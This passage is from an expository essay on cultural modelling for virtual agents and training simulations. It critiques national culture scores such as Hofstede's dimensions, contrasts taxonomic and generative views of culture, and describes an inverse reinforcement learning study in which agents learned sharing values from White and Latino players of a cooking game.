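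He also wrote that dimensions are constructs that don't exist in an absolute sense, and that researchers should drop them if they stop explaining and predicting behaviour. McSweeney (2010), in *How Not to Do Cross Cultural Analysis*, applied that test to a case study Hofstede had used in several publications, and found that it had no explanatory or predictive power. One bad case study is a reason to be careful about using a score to explain a character's behaviour, though it doesn't refute hundreds of correlations.

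*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies that had used Hofstede's dimensions and found that only 16–21% of the variation in values lay between countries rather than within them. Occupation explained more of the variation than country on some dimensions, even though the analysis used only seven occupations and 32 countries or regions. For power distance, occupation accounted for about half of the variation. Taras and his colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work-related values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away. Similarly, Farid's rank might be a better guide than his nationality to how he treats his superiors.

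The 80% figure is based on sample averages, so it describes individuals only approximately. It includes differences between studies, such as when researchers collected the data, and leaves out differences between people in the same sample. Country accounts for even less of the variation in single survey answers. Hofstede reported 4.2% in his own survey, although single answers are also a noisy measure of a person's values.

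An agent with a country's average score would be a poor prediction of the next person a trainee meets, as a rough calculation shows. It assumes that two countries' averages are far apart, by two standard deviations of the country averages, and that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in each country. If country accounts for 20% of the variation between people, a random person from the lower-scoring country will outscore a random person from the higher-scoring one about 24% of the time. If country accounts for 4.2%, this happens about 38% of the time.

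This criticism may apply less to hand-written norms than to scores. Taras and colleagues studied only values, and note that country may be the best grouping for language, customs or artefacts. A rule about taking off one's shoes describes such a custom. But even customs don't always follow borders. The British created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience, and in some regions people on both sides of a border share practically the same culture.

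### Traits or a way of making sense

In *Postcolonial Computing*, Irani, Vertesi and colleagues (2010) reject describing a culture by its typical traits, even with better averages. They call this the taxonomic view. One of them had interned for a company that wanted to sell home sensors for elderly people in Brazil, Russia, India and China. Because travel money was short, the company sent the researcher to immigrant families in and around an American town to learn how each national culture thought about ageing. The families called themselves American in some contexts and foreign in others, and their daily lives connected them to communities in both the United States and their countries of origin, so no national profile would have fitted them.

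Irani's team prefers a generative view, which treats culture as a lens through which people make sense of the world together. People take part in several cultures at once, including those of their profession, class and family, and they keep remaking them in everyday encounters. On this view, the developer should ask how a gift gets its meaning in a particular encounter. Suppose Farid and a foreign colleague have joked for years about Farid's refusal to drink. A bottle from that colleague on his last day might be a sign of affection, even though Farid will pour it away.

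The builders of hand-made agents also considered interpretation. D'Andrade's rules are about what an action counts as, and Traum's *Models of Culture for Virtual Human Conversation* includes interpreting the meaning of actions among the uses of cultural knowledge. The disagreement is over whether an author can write the interpretations down in advance. In a CAB file, the bottle has the same effects after years of friendship as on the first day. A language model could take the old joke into account if the prompt included it, so a language model fits the generative view better.

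The generative view is less helpful to someone who has to build an agent soon. It explains why a profile will fail in some meetings, but not what the captain should say next. A typical pattern is also a reasonable first guess for a soldier who knows nothing about Iraq, if the instructor presents it as a guess.

### Norms that change and norms in dispute

Irani and colleagues also object that Hofstede's scores describe a culture at one moment, while designers often introduce technology to change how people live. Software for small loans, for example, can change who has power within a household. An assistant that had learned a village's customs before the loans arrived might keep sending a woman's questions about money to her husband.

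Hofstede expected little change because he believed that his dimensions had centuries-old roots, and he reported that recent repetitions of the survey showed no loss of validity. Taras's team found that power distance and uncertainty avoidance had been falling worldwide, while individualism and masculinity were more stable. Both findings can be true, because countries can all move in the same direction and keep their ranking. The ranking is enough for comparing countries, but an agent needs the current level of each dimension. With an old power distance score, Farid could be more deferential than any real captain of his generation.

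A developer can deal with cultural change by dating the file and updating it, but an update won't settle a dispute within the culture. Imagine that half the captains in a city would give religious observance a weight of 10 and the other half would give it 0. The average is 5, so Farid would lose 4.75 points for observance over the bottle, when a real captain would lose either 9.5 or none. If an expert instead chooses 10, the file represents only one side of a local disagreement, and a trainee who meets Farid can't tell that the other side exists. It would be more accurate to write two captains and tell the trainee that they disagree.

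### Repairs for a fixed profile

If every captain refuses the bottle in the same way, trainees will learn a stereotype, even if the captains' behaviour is accurate on average. The TNO agent can combine several weighted sets of norms, which would represent the two groups of captains well. But combining them can miss expectations that apply only to a combination of identities. For example, people in a conservative town might expect things of a policewoman that they don't expect of other women or of policemen.

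Adjusting the agent's personality traits is a weaker repair, because they mostly change how strongly it reacts. Making the captain calmer would not make him like whisky. To do that, the author has to change the captain's values.

A third possibility is to create many individuals. Greco and colleagues generated 93,312 personas, which avoids a single national type. But each combination of traits appears once, so combinations that are very rare among real people are as common as ordinary ones. The model that wrote the personas also chose their countries and jobs, which vary much less than their values. The United States was the most frequent country, North America and Europe dominated the list, and more than a fifth of the personas worked in education.

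Building each agent from a real survey respondent would preserve the combinations of values that exist and how common they are. Atif's team did this, but many of its agents never expressed the values they were given, so a realistic sample of profiles doesn't guarantee a realistic sample of behaviour.

### Learning from what people do

All these repairs begin with someone's description of a culture. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, instead had agents learn from people's behaviour, using inverse reinforcement learning. This method infers which rewards would explain the behaviour, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer specifies the rewards and the agent learns how to earn them.

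The team recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. Each played a cooking game for three rounds of 60 seconds and earned 10 points for every onion soup they delivered. In the first round, the player had a short walk to the onions, while a second cook had a long one and kept calling for help. The player could help by leaving an onion on a counter between the two kitchens, but this took time away from making their own soup. The players didn't know that the second cook was a computer program.

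Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White players 0.14 (F = 11.81, p < .001). The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, larger than the averages, so players within each group varied widely.

The agents learned from 2,958 short recordings of what players did after picking up an onion. In 476 of these, the player gave the onion away. The program described each moment of the game with 18 numbers, such as the player's position and whether the other cook had an onion, and a small neural network turned them into a reward. The learning then repeated four steps:

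1. Guess a reward for each situation.
2. Train an agent to earn as much of that reward as possible.
3. Compare how often the agent and the human players end up in each situation.
4. Raise the reward for situations that the humans reach more often than the agent, and lower it for those they reach less often.

The team trained one agent on each group, one on only the selfish recordings, and one on only the generous recordings. The table shows how much each agent valued the other cook having an onion, on a scale where onions in its own pot are worth 1.

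| Agent's training data | Value of the other cook having an onion |
|---|---|
| Selfish recordings | 0 |
| White players | 0.08 |
| Latino players | 0.27 |
| Generous recordings | 1 |

These numbers serve the same purpose as the weights in a CAB file and are just as easy to read, but they come from behaviour instead of an author's guess. The team still chose by hand what the agent could observe, much as a CAB author chooses the states. If players had shared onions because the other cook seemed older, the agent could not have learned that.

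In six new kitchens, including some where helping took longer than cooking, the Latino agent's learned rewards also favoured sharing more than the White agent's did. The team then applied the values in the table to a different problem. At each step, an agent with a regular salary could keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent. The Latino agent again gave more often. But the researchers had told the program that money corresponded to onions in the cooking game. No people played the donation game, so the result shows that the agent was consistent but not whether Latino people would donate more than White people.

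Oliveira and colleagues mention an earlier study by Cronk, in which Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when the researcher presented it as part of a local gift-giving tradition. If a new description can change how people share, an agent can't safely assume that an onion, a coin and a cow count as the same kind of gift.

Some of the gap between 0.08 and 0.27 may reflect gender rather than culture. An earlier version of the study, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), reports that men shared more than women, and that this difference was about twice as large as the one between the ethnic groups. Men made up 48% of the Latino players and 22% of the White players. The researchers found that Latino players still shared significantly more after controlling for gender, but they sorted the training recordings by ethnicity alone. Gender,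 age, ethnicity and political views together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing.

The second round raises a bigger problem for the idea of a setting. Players moved to the harder kitchen, where the program gave onions to half of them and none to the rest. Back in the easier kitchen for the third round, those who had received help shared about twice as much as before, while the others hardly changed. An agent with a fixed value of 0.08 or 0.27 would not reproduce this increase, which followed just one minute of help. The difference between Latino and White players was statistically significant only in the first round, the only round the agents learned from.

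Cooking games also show how hard it is to isolate a single value. A player who gives nothing away may be selfish, or may love making soup. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a method that estimates altruism and enjoyment of the task separately for simulated cooks, some of whom value cooking, some delivering and some both. A developer can then set an AI partner's altruism to any level, which comes close to loading a value like a setting, though only for one value in one small cooking game. With a rival method, raising the partner's intended altruism didn't benefit the cook and sometimes made things worse.

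Learning from behaviour could keep an agent up to date as a community changes, but nobody yet knows how much data that would take outside a game. The players here received a flat $2, so they gave up only points by being generous. People also don't always do what they think is right. An agent that watched a corrupt police station would learn to value bribes, and one that watched a prejudiced community could learn its prejudices. Oliveira's team suggests filtering what the agent learns and does, to keep out discrimination and illegal conduct. Someone would have to decide what the filter blocks, so even this agent would need some norms written by a person.
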